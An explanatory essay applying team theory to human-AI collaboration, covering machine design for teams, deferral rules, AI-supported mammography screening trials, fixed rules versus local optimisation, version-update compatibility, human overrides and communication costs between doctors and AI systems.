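The choice of machine can change the team's loss by an arbitrarily large amount. In an example from Greenwood and colleagues, the right actions are 0 and 1 in one row and 0 and N in the other. As N grows, the team's loss grows in proportion to N² with the most accurate standalone machine but stays at 1/8 with the best machine for the team.

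### Finding the best machine for the team

Greenwood and colleagues prove that the designer only has to choose which of the human's categories, the rows, the machine should be built for. The machine's best action in each column is then the average of the right actions over the chosen rows. The team's loss is the variation in the right action within each row the human keeps, plus the variation within each column among the rows the machine takes. So the human should keep rows in which the right action hardly varies, and the machine should take rows whose right actions are similar in each column.

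A human who sees five features can sort cases into 32 categories, and a designer could choose among more than 4 billion sets of those categories. The problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works every time. But Greenwood and colleagues found fast methods for two common situations.

In the first situation, the right action is the sum of two independent parts, one that depends on what the human sees and one that depends on what the machine sees. The human's loss is the same in every row because she lacks the same information each time, so only the similarity of the machine's rows matters. The designer can sort the rows by the human's part and check only runs of neighbouring rows. In the second situation, one member has only a few features that the other lacks. A designer can also check quickly whether any machine would bring the team's loss to zero.

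A company would more likely proceed by trial and error. It could release a general machine, see which cases people hand over, redesign the machine for those cases, and repeat. This finds the best machine in one round in the dosing example, but it can also get stuck. Suppose the right doses are instead 0 and 10 for patients with healthy kidneys, and 0 and 22 for the others. The most accurate machine gives 0 and 16 and has a loss of 18 for each group. The doctor's losses alone would be 25 and 121, so she hands over everyone, and the company sees no reason to change the machine. But if the machine gave 0 and 22, she would keep the patients with healthy kidneys, and the team's loss would fall from 18 to 12.5. The pair is stuck in the same way as the doctor and AI who both followed the worse protocol.

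Greenwood and colleagues simulated this process on random tasks in which the right action was a weighted sum of the features. Repeated redesign found the best machine 39% of the time when the human and the machine each saw one feature. When each saw six, the figure rose to 52%, and the typical loss was close to the lowest possible. The process did worse when the human saw many features and the machine few, finding the best machine only 26% of the time when the human saw six and the machine saw one.

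The stuck example also shows that heavy use of an AI doesn't mean it is well designed. The doctor used the worse machine for every patient and would have used the better one for only half of them. A company that wants its product used as much as possible can do much more harm. If the right doses are 100 and 110 in one row and 0 and 210 in the other, any machine that the doctor would use for both rows leaves the team with a loss of at least 4,525, compared with 12.5 for a machine built only for the second row.

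### When people hand over the wrong cases

This all assumes the human knows how well the machine does in each of her categories. That knowledge matters more with a specialized machine than with a general one. In the first dosing example, suppose the doctor mistakenly hands the machine a share e of the patients with damaged kidneys. The team's loss is 13e with the specialized machine and 3.25 + 3.25e with the general one, so the specialized machine is better as long as e is below one third. That leaves a lot of room for mistakes, but each redesign changes what the machine is good at, and users have to learn it again.

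People may also hand over too little to an AI. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three and decided at every turn whether to use an AI. In one game the AI proposed moves, in another it commented on the player's own moves, and in a third it could make the moves itself. 44% of players preferred the AI that proposed moves, and 19% preferred the one that acted for them. Yet the group's total gains rose significantly only in the games where the AI could act. In the other two, people often changed or ignored suggestions that would have created more value. The players were bargaining for their own profit rather than working as a team, so the size of the gain may not carry over to teams, but the reluctance to hand over control probably does.

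### When the AI passes cases to the human

Computer scientists call the opposite arrangement *learning to defer*. A program sees the same information x as the AI. For each case, it either lets the AI answer or defers to the human. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, state the rule that leads to the fewest wrong answers, which is to defer when

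P(human is right | x) > max P(y | x)

where the maximum is over the possible answers y. The right-hand side is the chance that the most likely answer is correct, given x. An AI that makes perfect use of x will be right that often.

A human who knew only x could never meet this condition, because her information would be redundant. So if the AI is that good, the only reason to defer is that the human knows something besides x. But the AI has no access to that extra information, so it can't predict when her knowledge will help.

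For example, suppose the AI is right for 80% of the patients whose scans look a certain way. The doctor has treated 60% of these patients before. She is right for 95% of those and only 50% of the rest. The AI has no record of which patients she has treated. Her average accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%, so the AI never defers to her, and the team is right 80% of the time. If the AI had that record, it would defer to her on the patients she has treated, and the team would be right 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89% of the time.

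The doctor knows which patients are hers, so the team would also reach 89% if she did the sorting. But she would have to look at every case, and hospitals often want an AI to sort so that she doesn't have to. If the AI's accuracy instead varied with something that only the AI could see, the AI would be the better sorter.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that hidden information does no harm only if it never changes whether the human or the AI is more accurate. If the doctor were right about 95% of her own patients and 85% of the rest, the program would correctly defer to her every time.

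The program also has to estimate the human's accuracy well. An estimate is *calibrated* for a group of cases if it matches how often the human is right in that group. In the example, an estimate of 77% is calibrated for the whole group but doesn't help sort the patients within it. The program's estimates need to be calibrated for groups small enough to separate the cases where the human is better from those where the AI is. The more specialized her skill, the smaller these groups become. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a program able to track her skill that closely might make her unnecessary. This applies only to her skill in using x, since tracking that skill doesn't reveal what only she can see.

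They conclude that when the human and the AI know very different things, it is more natural to combine their judgements than to choose between them. The human's answer reflects some of her private information. In the example, if the doctor gave a diagnosis for every patient and mentioned which ones she had treated before, a program could use her answer for those and the AI's for the rest, and reach 89%.

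Their experiments tested one method of combining, which multiplies the AI's probability for each condition by how often the human gives their answer when that condition is present. In one test, the AI classified photographs of skin lesions, and a second program simulated a human who knew only the patient's age and sex and where the lesion was. The better calibrated the AI was, the better the combined predictions were. Better calibration did not have this effect when the simulated human used the same photographs, or when real people and an AI classified the same pictures of everyday objects. The method neglects correlation, so it works best when the members know different things, which is when deferral has the most trouble. The case against deferral rests on a proof, since nobody in these experiments had to decide when to defer. Combining also takes the human's time on every case.

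In the proof, the human gives the same answer whether or not she knows why she received the case, but knowing why can improve her answer. In the rare-disease example from an earlier section, neither the doctor's flag nor the AI's justifies treatment alone, but the two together do. Suppose the AI sends the doctor only the patients it flags, 1,069 out of every 100,000. If she ignores why she received them, she treats nobody, and the pair gains nothing. If she takes the AI's flag into account, she treats the patients she also flags, and the pair gains 39 per 100,000 patients. That is as much as they gain by pooling, and she examines only about 1% of all patients.

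### Sorting mammograms

MASAI, the Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, tested a sorting rule in ordinary practice. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with an AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram but never made the final decision about a patient.

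The AI also advised the radiologists, who could see its score from the start. When the score was 8 or more, they read the mammogram first and then switched on marks showing areas the AI had flagged as suspicious. The researchers showed the scores hoping that radiologists would look harder where cancer was likely and raise fewer false alarms where it wasn't. The rare-disease example uses the AI's sorting in the same way.

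| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last two rows come from the trial's latest publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due, or within two years. They were the trial's main outcome because screening could find more cancers just by finding ones that would never have caused trouble. The researchers aimed to show that the AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than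 20%. They succeeded, as the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That confidence interval is too wide to show that the AI *reduced* the rate. Even so, screening that is about as safe and takes far fewer readings is a large gain where radiologists are scarce.

Radiologists in the trial had some private information. They could recall a woman because of symptoms she had reported, which the AI's score didn't take into account because it was based on the mammogram. They did so 169 times with the AI and 180 times without it, so this information still affected decisions when most women had only one reader. These counts don't show how many of the recalled women had cancer, so we can't tell from them how much the information helped.

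The radiologists also often overruled the AI. They had instructions to recall the women with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Recalling all 655 would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 they made. The radiologists clearly contributed something, but they may have read the same image better rather than seen anything the AI couldn't. To separate the two, a trial would need one group in which the AI decided alone and another in which radiologists saw only the mammogram, and MASAI had neither.

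A Spanish trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, described in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast*, went further and let the AI label low-risk examinations as normal with no human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. According to the abstract on Cancer.fr, this reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists could no longer use anything they might have known about the low-risk women. If the team missed some cancers as a result, it found a larger number of extra cancers in the other examinations.

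Recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the trial allowed. The sorting can't have caused this directly, because the AI never recalled anyone in the low-risk group. All the extra recalls came from examinations that two radiologists had read, so the AI's advice, or the radiologists' response to it, is the more likely cause.

A sorting rule that works in one hospital may also need adjusting in another. Google's mammography AI did well on past cases from five British screening services, but *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 sites ran it on new cases, the data had shifted enough that the researchers had to reset its threshold. In MASAI, the makers had set the AI to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of mammograms, but it gave that score to only 7.2%, which meant somewhat fewer second readings. Under the Spanish rule, a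 similar shift would change how many women have mammograms that no radiologist reads.

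## When a fixed rule does better than each member optimising alone

The Spanish screening rule kept radiologists from using anything they knew about low-risk women, yet the team found more cancers overall. This is a *fixed rule*, an instruction set in advance that leaves a member little or no freedom to respond to its own information. A fixed rule can't beat the jointly optimal pair of rules, because that pair is the best of all possible pairs, including those that contain the fixed rule. But it can beat *local optimisation*, in which each member does what looks best from its own information and ignores how the other will act. A human and an AI will tend to optimise locally if developers train the AI on its own and the human keeps working as before.

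### Two members who overcorrect

Suppose q is −0.9 in the nurses and beds example, so nurses and beds largely replace each other. Suppose also that the correlation r between the doctor's sign and the AI's is 0.9, so the two signs nearly always agree.

On a night when both signs equal 1, if the doctor and the AI each act as though the other did nothing, the doctor calls in one unit of nurses and the AI opens one unit of beds. Either step alone would have been worth 1, but together they are worth only 0.2 because most of the second step duplicates the first. The averages over all nights are as follows.

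| Arrangement | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Each member acts as though the other did nothing | 0.38 |
| The doctor acts on her own signal and the AI stands still | 1.00 |
| Each member makes half the change its signal suggests | 1.095 |
| Best separate rules | 1.105 |
| Pooling | 2.00 |

The best multiplier is 0.55, so each member reacts 1.8 times as strongly as it should when it optimises alone. If the AI is told to stand still, the pair loses the AI's information but also avoids the duplication, and it earns 90% of what the best separate rules would earn. Halving both reactions does even better.

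Pooling earns much more because half of its payoff comes from the small differences between the two signs. Neither member can see those differences alone, and even the best separate rules capture only about a tenth of their value. The fixed rule therefore earns only a little less than the best the pair could do without communicating.

In general, local optimisation yields 2 + 2qr and a fixed rule that silences one member yields 1, so the fixed rule does better when qr is below −1/2. With q = −0.5 and r = 0.6, local optimisation yields 1.4 and is better. If qr is positive, the members react too weakly, and silencing one of them lowers the payoff.

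Standing still is also close to the AI's best response when the doctor can't change her habits. If she keeps a multiplier of 1, the AI's best multiplier is 0.19, and the pair earns 1.04.

### Arrow's cap

A fixed rule can also restrict a member only some of the time. Arrow gives an example in which several managers each control one resource, and each alone knows how much of it they have. Suppose the doctor has spare nursing hours, the scheduling AI has spare theatre hours, and an hour of surgery needs one hour of each. An hour of surgery is worth 1, and an hour of either resource is worth 0.25 elsewhere. The two supplies are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

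If both members knew both supplies, each would commit an amount equal to the smaller supply. Arrow proves that without that knowledge, the best rule is a cap, under which each member commits everything it has up to a certain amount and keeps the rest. Committing another hour produces more surgery only if the other member has committed more hours than this member already has. The chance of that falls as the commitment grows, while the value of keeping an hour stays at 0.25, so at some point a member should stop. The stopping point doesn't depend on how much the member has left, because its own supply reveals nothing about the other's. The two caps must also be equal, since the team would waste anything committed above the lower one.

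At the best cap c, raising both caps slightly gains as much as it loses. The raise adds surgery only if both members have more than c, which has probability (1 − c)². It takes time worth 0.25 an hour from each member who has more than c, so the expected loss is 2 × 0.25 × (1 − c). The gain and loss are equal at c = 0.5.

| Rule | Gain over keeping everything |
|---|---|
| Each member expects nothing from the other | 0 |
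| Commit everything | 0.083 |
| Cap of 0.75 | 0.094 |
| Cap of 0.5 | 0.104 |
| Full information | 0.167 |

If each member acts as though the other did nothing, neither commits anything, and even the crude rule of committing everything does better. Each member would choose the cap of 0.75 if it expected the other to commit everything.

The pair can get stuck at a cap of 0.75. If one member lowers its cap alone, the team loses as much surgery as if both had lowered theirs, but only that member saves hours. Every common cap from 0 to 0.75 is member-by-member optimal. Radner's theorem can't rule this out, because the amount of surgery has a kink where the two commitments are equal. Somebody therefore has to set the cap for both members.

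### Adapting and staying predictable

A member who responds to local facts uses them better but becomes harder for others to predict. Dessein and Santos (2006) built a team model of this trade-off in *Adaptive Organizations*. Each worker has a main action, which should fit a local fact only that worker sees, and a supporting action, which should match the other worker's main action. The organization has a plan based on the expected facts. The workers tell each other what they see, but each message gets through with probability p.

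If φ is the importance of fitting the local facts and β the importance of coordination, each of two workers should depart from the plan by the following share of what the local fact would justify:

φ / (φ + β(1 − p))

With φ = 1, β = 4 and local facts with a variance of 1, the losses per task are as follows.

| Chance a message gets through | Best share | Loss with best share | Loss with full adaptation | Loss with fixed plan |
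|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The fixed plan beats full adaptation when β(1 − p) is greater than φ, that is, when coordination matters a lot and messages often fail. Dessein and Santos take an example from Kodak, where groups designed the parts of a camera at the same time. The groups made changes, often improvements, without telling each other, and the parts didn't fit together.

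Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, found a similar condition for a planner who can either order a quantity from a producer or name a price and let the producer, who knows its own costs, choose how much to make. Let C be how fast the marginal cost rises with output, and B how fast the marginal benefit falls. If the marginal cost turns out to be higher than expected by z, a producer facing a fixed price cuts output by z/C. The best cut is only z/(B + C), because each lost unit makes the remaining ones more valuable. If z has a variance of σ², the average gain from letting the producer choose is

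σ²(C − B) / 2C²

The planner should therefore order a quantity when B is greater than C. If σ² and C are 1 and B is 3, a producer left free to choose reacts four times as strongly as it should, and the result is worse by 1 than if the planner had ordered a quantity. If B is 0.5 instead, letting the producer choose is better by 0.25.

Both conditions follow from the same arithmetic. When the payoff is quadratic, a reaction twice as strong as the best one gains nothing over not reacting, and a stronger one does worse. In the example with nurses and beds, the members react 1.8 times as strongly as they should, so they still do better than if neither reacted.

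Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient, since some could fly more cheaply than others. But offering a price leaves the number of flights uncertain, and too few would be a disaster. A factory that needs specialized ball bearings has a similar problem, because a shortage leaves other workers and materials idle. Discretion is safer when the team can easily replace what one member fails to provide.

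Letting members optimise alone is also safer when many members make independent errors. If ten producers with independent costs replace the single one in the example with B = 3, freedom gains 0.35 instead of losing 1, because their reactions partly cancel out and the producers with lower costs produce more. Producers that use the same technology have similar costs, so they behave more like one big producer. Many copies of one AI model probably would too, since they tend to react to the same facts in the same way.

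In both models, the choice between the fixed plan and full adaptation matters more when local facts are more variable, but which one is better doesn't change. Organizations can avoid the trade-off by giving connected tasks to one worker, who then always knows what the other action will be. Dessein and Santos find that this becomes more attractive as local facts become more variable, although it gives up the benefits of specialization. They also find that organizations that adapt a little tend to do worse than very rigid or very flexible ones, because broad jobs and freedom to adapt make each other more useful.

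Even when coordination matters a great deal, managers may coordinate better among themselves than under central control. Alonso and colleagues show that as failures of coordination become more damaging, self-interested managers listen to each other more but send less informative reports to headquarters.

### AI updates that break a human's expectations

A user who has worked with an AI for a year has learned where it makes mistakes. An update changes the AI's rule but not the user's, so the pair can do worse even if the AI becomes more accurate.

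*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which people inspected boxes with the help of an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so people could not learn to inspect boxes themselves, only to recognise when Marvin was wrong, for example about blue squares. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting earned nothing on average. Someone who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn 3.2 cents per box on average.

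Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Teams did better when the remaining errors were all of a kind people already knew, such as mistakes on *small* blue squares. When the update introduced new errors, teams did worse than those that had kept the old Marvin, and recovered only as people learned the new pattern.

In the worst case, all the new errors fall on boxes where the user trusts Marvin. She still works out the 20% of boxes that Marvin used to get wrong, although she no longer needs to, and accepts its advice on the other 80%, which include the 15% of all boxes that it now gets wrong. She earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per box. Once she has learned the new errors, she will earn 3.4 cents per box, only 0.2 more than before the update. To make up for the loss, she would have to use the new version for about 15 times as long as it took her to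 learn it.

The game removed people's own expertise, which in a real job might help them notice an AI's new mistakes. But such mistakes are common. Bansal and colleagues compared prediction programs trained on 200 examples with successors trained on 5,000. One successor, which predicted deaths in hospital, was right in only 40% of the cases that the earlier program had got right.

Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of small open models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one programming test, the old versions solved 121 to 296 tasks, and each new version failed 17 to 40 of the tasks its predecessor had solved. The models didn't use extended reasoning, so the rates for today's leading models may be quite different.

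Sending risky questions back to the old version is difficult. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was a good guide to which of the old model's correct answers it had broken, but only when the researchers first picked out the questions the old model had answered correctly. A real user couldn't do that, and without that step the new model's confidence was only slightly better than chance. In three trials, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of questions back. The better of two signals caught 29% to 40% of the broken answers, but only one trial showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because the old version got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

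Developers can instead penalize new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues found that this made updates considerably more compatible at first, with little loss of accuracy, but that further gains in compatibility required larger losses. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues adjusted the penalty to each user's experience and improved the trade-off by about 20% on average, and by far more for some users.

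Users also need help to see what has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people take longer to adapt when they can't tell how an update has altered the AI's reasoning. In an experiment in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected a program that moved around a grid, then decided whether to accept an updated version. They tended to assume their corrections had helped, although the researchers had told them updates could make the program worse. They judged the updates most accurately, especially the harmful ones, after watching the two versions side by side in a situation where the versions' scores differed most.

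A hospital therefore has a reason to keep an AI's behavior fixed for a while and save small improvements for occasional, well-explained updates. But it shouldn't delay an update that corrects a dangerous error, because doctors may not have learned to catch the error.

### People who override

Many organizations give people a recommendation from a test or an algorithm and let them override it. Overriding lets people use what only they know, but it also lets them make mistakes the recommendation would have avoided. If the recommendation is right 80% of the time and there are only two options, a person who overrides at random replaces a right decision with a wrong one four times out of five. When both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding helps only if the recommendation is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrides.

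In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still choose applicants with lower scores. Among managers with similar applicants, those who did so more often ended up with workers who left sooner. If the managers had mostly been using good private information, their exceptions should have led to better hires. However, how long workers stay is only one measure of a good hire, and some managers may have cared about other measures.

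*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them did no better than if they had overridden at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant private information and overreact less to striking events. These results are partly estimates, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

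The managers and judges in these studies misused information, much as the radiologists in an earlier section did. Neither study shows that overcorrection was the problem, since the algorithms didn't respond to what people did. Misuse of information is a separate reason for a fixed rule, and it applies even when coordination is unimportant. A rule that every judge must follow the algorithm would prevent good overrides as well as bad ones. When misuse is the problem, a court could instead let only the best judges override the algorithm, but it would need many past decisions by each judge to distinguish skill from luck.

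### What AI developers say about rules and judgement

Developers face the same choice when they decide how an AI should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models. It generally favors good values and judgement over strict rules, because judgement can adapt to new situations. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles rather than "mechanically follow specific rules". The constitution acknowledges that judgement is less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate than rules.

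Anthropic says clear rules make the most sense in three situations. The first is when errors are so harmful that it becomes critical to predict and evaluate the AI's behavior. This resembles Weitzman's case of the rescue flights, where small departures from the right quantity do great harm. The second is when individual judgement may not be robust enough, as with most of the judges who overrode the algorithm. The third is when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the AI. Team theory doesn't cover this third situation, because a manipulator doesn't share the team's goal.

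OpenAI raises a different concern in explaining its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. It cites the value of human autonomy and intellectual freedom. This argument is about who has the right to decide, so it would still hold if the model's judgement were excellent. When the rules are unclear, the document's preamble helps to interpret them, which leaves room for broader aims.

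Both companies therefore combine rules with judgement. The results above give one more reason for rules when a human works closely with an AI, because the human has to predict what the AI will do. A written rule helps the human predict this only if the AI follows it, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

The usual objection to fixed rules is that they fail in cases their makers didn't think of. Team theory understates this problem because it assumes that whoever chooses the rules can list every state and give it a probability. A state missing from the list can't influence the choice, however badly the rule would work there.

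In the example with nurses and beds, the rule that the AI should stand still earns 0.62 more than local optimisation on an ordinary night. If one night in a hundred is of a kind nobody foresaw, local optimisation would have to earn about 61 more than the rule on those nights to make up the difference. That is possible if following the rule would lead to deaths. But local optimisation may also fail on such nights, because developers trained the AI on the cases they knew about and the doctor has no experience of how it behaves in others.

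It is better to keep the rule for ordinary cases and have a procedure for exceptions. Garicano and Prat describe *management by exception*, in which members work independently until one notices something abnormal and calls an emergency meeting. Suppose a meeting lets the doctor and the AI pool their information but takes time worth 1. Meeting every night then earns 2 − 1 = 1, the same as never meeting and having the AI stand still. The pair earns 1.09 if the AI calls a meeting only when its sign is more than one unit above or below the usual level, which happens on about a third of nights.

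The gain here is small because the AI's sign is a poor guide to how far it differs from the doctor's. An exception clause works better when its trigger is closely related to the rule's failures. The trigger also has to be recognizable to members and hard to use as an excuse, or the exceptions will become as frequent and as mistaken as most of the judges' overrides.

Some unforeseen cases will look ordinary to both members, so neither will call a meeting. The hospital can discover these cases only by checking results afterwards, and it then has to change the rule. Arrow's cap is easy to change because the hospital can set a new number when it learns more about the supplies, and both members can keep following the same instruction.

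## What each arrangement requires the members to tell each other

Before an AI can call a meeting about an unusual night, it and the doctor have to agree on what counts as unusual and on what each will do if nobody calls. On the night itself, the call has to reach the doctor. All the arrangements in the earlier sections need some mix of agreement in advance, which takes effort once, and messages about the case at hand, which take effort each time.

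| Arrangement | Needed in advance | Sent in each case | If a message fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The instruction | Nothing | No message can fail |
| Separate rules | Both rules, which depend on how the actions interact and how the signals are related | Nothing | No message can fail |
| Delegation | Which cases go to whom | Nothing, or the case itself | Nobody handles the case, or both members do |
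| Reporting only exceptions | What counts as an exception, and what silence means | Nothing in ordinary cases, a report in the others | The receiver treats an exceptional case as ordinary |
| One-way report | The same as for separate rules, plus the meaning of the report | What one member knows | The receiver acts on its own information, while the sender counts on a response |
| Pooling | How the actions interact, and the meaning of both reports | Everything relevant that either member knows | The pair loses the information, and each member may be wrong about what the other knows |

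Messages can partly replace prior knowledge. In the example with nurses and beds, when each member acts only on its own sign, the best rules multiply each sign by 1/(1 − qr), so whoever sets them must know how the actions interact (q) and how closely the signs are correlated (r). If the members pool their signs, they need to know only q to choose the best actions, because neither has to guess what the other has seen. A hospital that has just installed an AI won't know r yet, so there is reason for the doctor and the AI to talk more at first.

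### The price of silence

Suppose the AI tells the doctor its sign y, and she tells it nothing. She now knows what the AI will do, so her best response is h = x + qa. The AI doesn't know x, but its best estimate of x is ry, so it expects her to do ry + qa. Its own best action is therefore a = y + q(ry + qa), or

a = (1 + qr)y / (1 − q²)

With the best rules, the expected payoff in this example is the average of hx + ay, which comes to

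1 + (1 + qr)² / (1 − q²)

A report from the doctor to the AI would be worth the same, because the example treats the two members alike.

| | q = 0.5, r = 0 | q = 0.5, r = 0.6 | q = −0.9, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 2.00 | 2.86 | 1.105 |
| One report | 2.33 | 3.25 | 1.19 |
| Pooling | 2.67 | 3.47 | 2.00 |

The second report adds q²(1 − r²)/(1 − q²), and the first adds (1 + qr)/(1 − qr) times that amount. In the first column, the two reports add the same amount. In the second column, the first report adds more, and in the third column, it adds only about a tenth as much as the second report.

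In the third column, much of the value of pooling comes from the small differences between the signs, as the previous section explained. Suppose the doctor's sign is 1 and the AI's is 0.5. If both members know this, the doctor should call in 2.9 units of nurses and the AI should close 2.1 units of beds. Each move would be far too large without the other member's opposite move. If only the doctor knows both signs, the AI opens 0.5 units of beds, and the best the doctor can do is call in 0.55 units of nurses to cover the rest.

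A hospital that tries out one channel at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the doctor and the AI should not report to each other. If each report takes time worth 0.3, the pair earns 1.105 with no reports, 0.89 with one and 1.40 with two. Few people seem to find the best design by intuition. In the study *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, sixty business and government executives recommended an information system for an imaginary sugar plantation. Only 10% chose the optimal one, and some of the others made recommendations that contradicted each other.

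The figure of 0.3 has to come from outside the model. As Garicano and Prat stress, team theory can compare the benefits of almost any pattern of communication, but it does not model the cost of communicating.

A lost report can leave the pair worse off than if they had never planned to communicate. With q = 0.5 and r = 0, an AI that believes its report arrived multiplies its sign by 1.33, since it expects the doctor to respond. If the report was lost, she follows her own sign, and the pair earns 1.89 instead of the 2 it would have earned without reports. An AI that knows one report in ten gets lost should use a multiplier of 1.29. The pair then earns 2.29 on average, so occasional losses do little harm as long as the AI allows for them.

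### Reporting only exceptions

Management by exception, described in the previous section, requires less communication. According to Garicano and Prat, Marschak and Radner showed how to work out which signals justify the fixed effort of holding a meeting.

The problem is easy to solve when only the AI reports. With q = 0.5 and r = 0, telling the doctor about a sign y adds y²/3 to the payoff, so a report is worth much more when y is far from zero. Suppose each report takes time worth 1/3. Reporting every night then earns the pair 2.33 − 0.33 = 2, the same as never reporting. If the AI reports only when y is above 1 or below −1, it reports on 32% of nights but still gains 80% of what nightly reports would add, and the pair earns 2.16 after subtracting the time spent on reports.

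Under such a rule, the doctor also learns something when the AI doesn't report. If the AI reported only when it expected to need many *more* beds than usual, with the same threshold of 1, its sign on silent nights would average 0.29 below the usual level. The doctor should then call in slightly fewer nurses on those nights.

A lost message is more dangerous when the AI reports only exceptional nights. Losing one of these reports reduces the payoff by an average of 1.12, compared with 0.44 for a lost nightly report. The doctor also can't tell that anything is missing, because a failed link and an ordinary night look the same to her. With nightly reports, she would notice the gap and could ask about it. A hospital that relies on exception reports therefore needs a simple, regular signal that the AI is still running, even if the signal carries no other information.

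### Sending a number instead of the facts

Even when a report is worthwhile, it seldom has to contain everything the sender knows. Thomas Marschak calls it wasteful to collect all the members' private information in one place, because much of it would not affect the decision.

Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, worked out how little can be enough. They studied a manager who divides a scarce resource among several enterprises. In a hospital, this could be an AI that divides nursing hours among wards. Only the AI knows how many hours there are. Each ward's doctor decides how many patients to admit, and only she knows how useful extra hours (g) and extra admissions (m) would be on her ward. If her ward gets K hours and she admits L patients, both measured from the usual level, the ward adds

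2gK + 2mL − K² − L² − 2qKL

to the team's payoff. The AI announces a price for an hour, which in effect tells the doctors how scarce hours are. Each doctor replies with the number of hours she would want at that price, and the AI then divides the hours.

She knows two facts but replies with a single number, and Groves and Radner prove that the team would do no better if she sent both facts. If she adjusts her admissions to the hours she gets, by choosing L = m − qK, her ward adds m² + 2(g − qm)K − (1 − q²)K². The AI therefore needs only g − qm to divide the hours well, and it can work that out from her demand.

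The exchange falls slightly short of complete communication because each doctor has to settle her admissions before she knows how many hours she will get, which depends partly on what the other doctors ask for. With many wards, the average demand is predictable and the loss becomes negligible. If q is 0.5, one exchange achieves at least 85% of the gain from complete communication when there are two wards and at least 96% when there are ten. The loss would disappear if the doctors spoke first and the AI answered, because the AI could then pass on what it had learned from the other doctors.

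These results assume a quadratic payoff, though Groves found approximate versions for other cases. They also assume that everyone already knows which number to send. The doctor and the AI must agree on the meaning of "demand" before the first night, and she has to use it as a report for the team's benefit. Her best decisions generally don't maximize her ward's own profit at the announced price.

### Shared codes

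A message that arrives can still fail if the two members understand it differently. *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2006) describes how two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing everyone on board. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" but the Army pilots did not, so the pilots didn't think they were breaching an order about aircraft in the zone. The two services also used different rules for the electronic signals that identify friendly aircraft.

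In their model, two people agree on a *code* before any case arrives. Each word covers a set of possible problems, and they can learn only a limited number of words. After hearing a word, the receiver has to work out which problem is the real one, which takes longer when the word covers more problems. One of their examples is a general practitioner who refers patients to a specialist.

Suppose an AI refers cases to a specialist and has two labels for three conditions, which make up 60%, 20% and 20% of cases. The specialist needs one unit of time for each condition that a label covers. If the common condition has its own label, the average time is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. If a rare condition has its own label instead, the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. Crémer and colleagues prove that the best code always uses precise words for frequent events and vaguer words for unusual ones.

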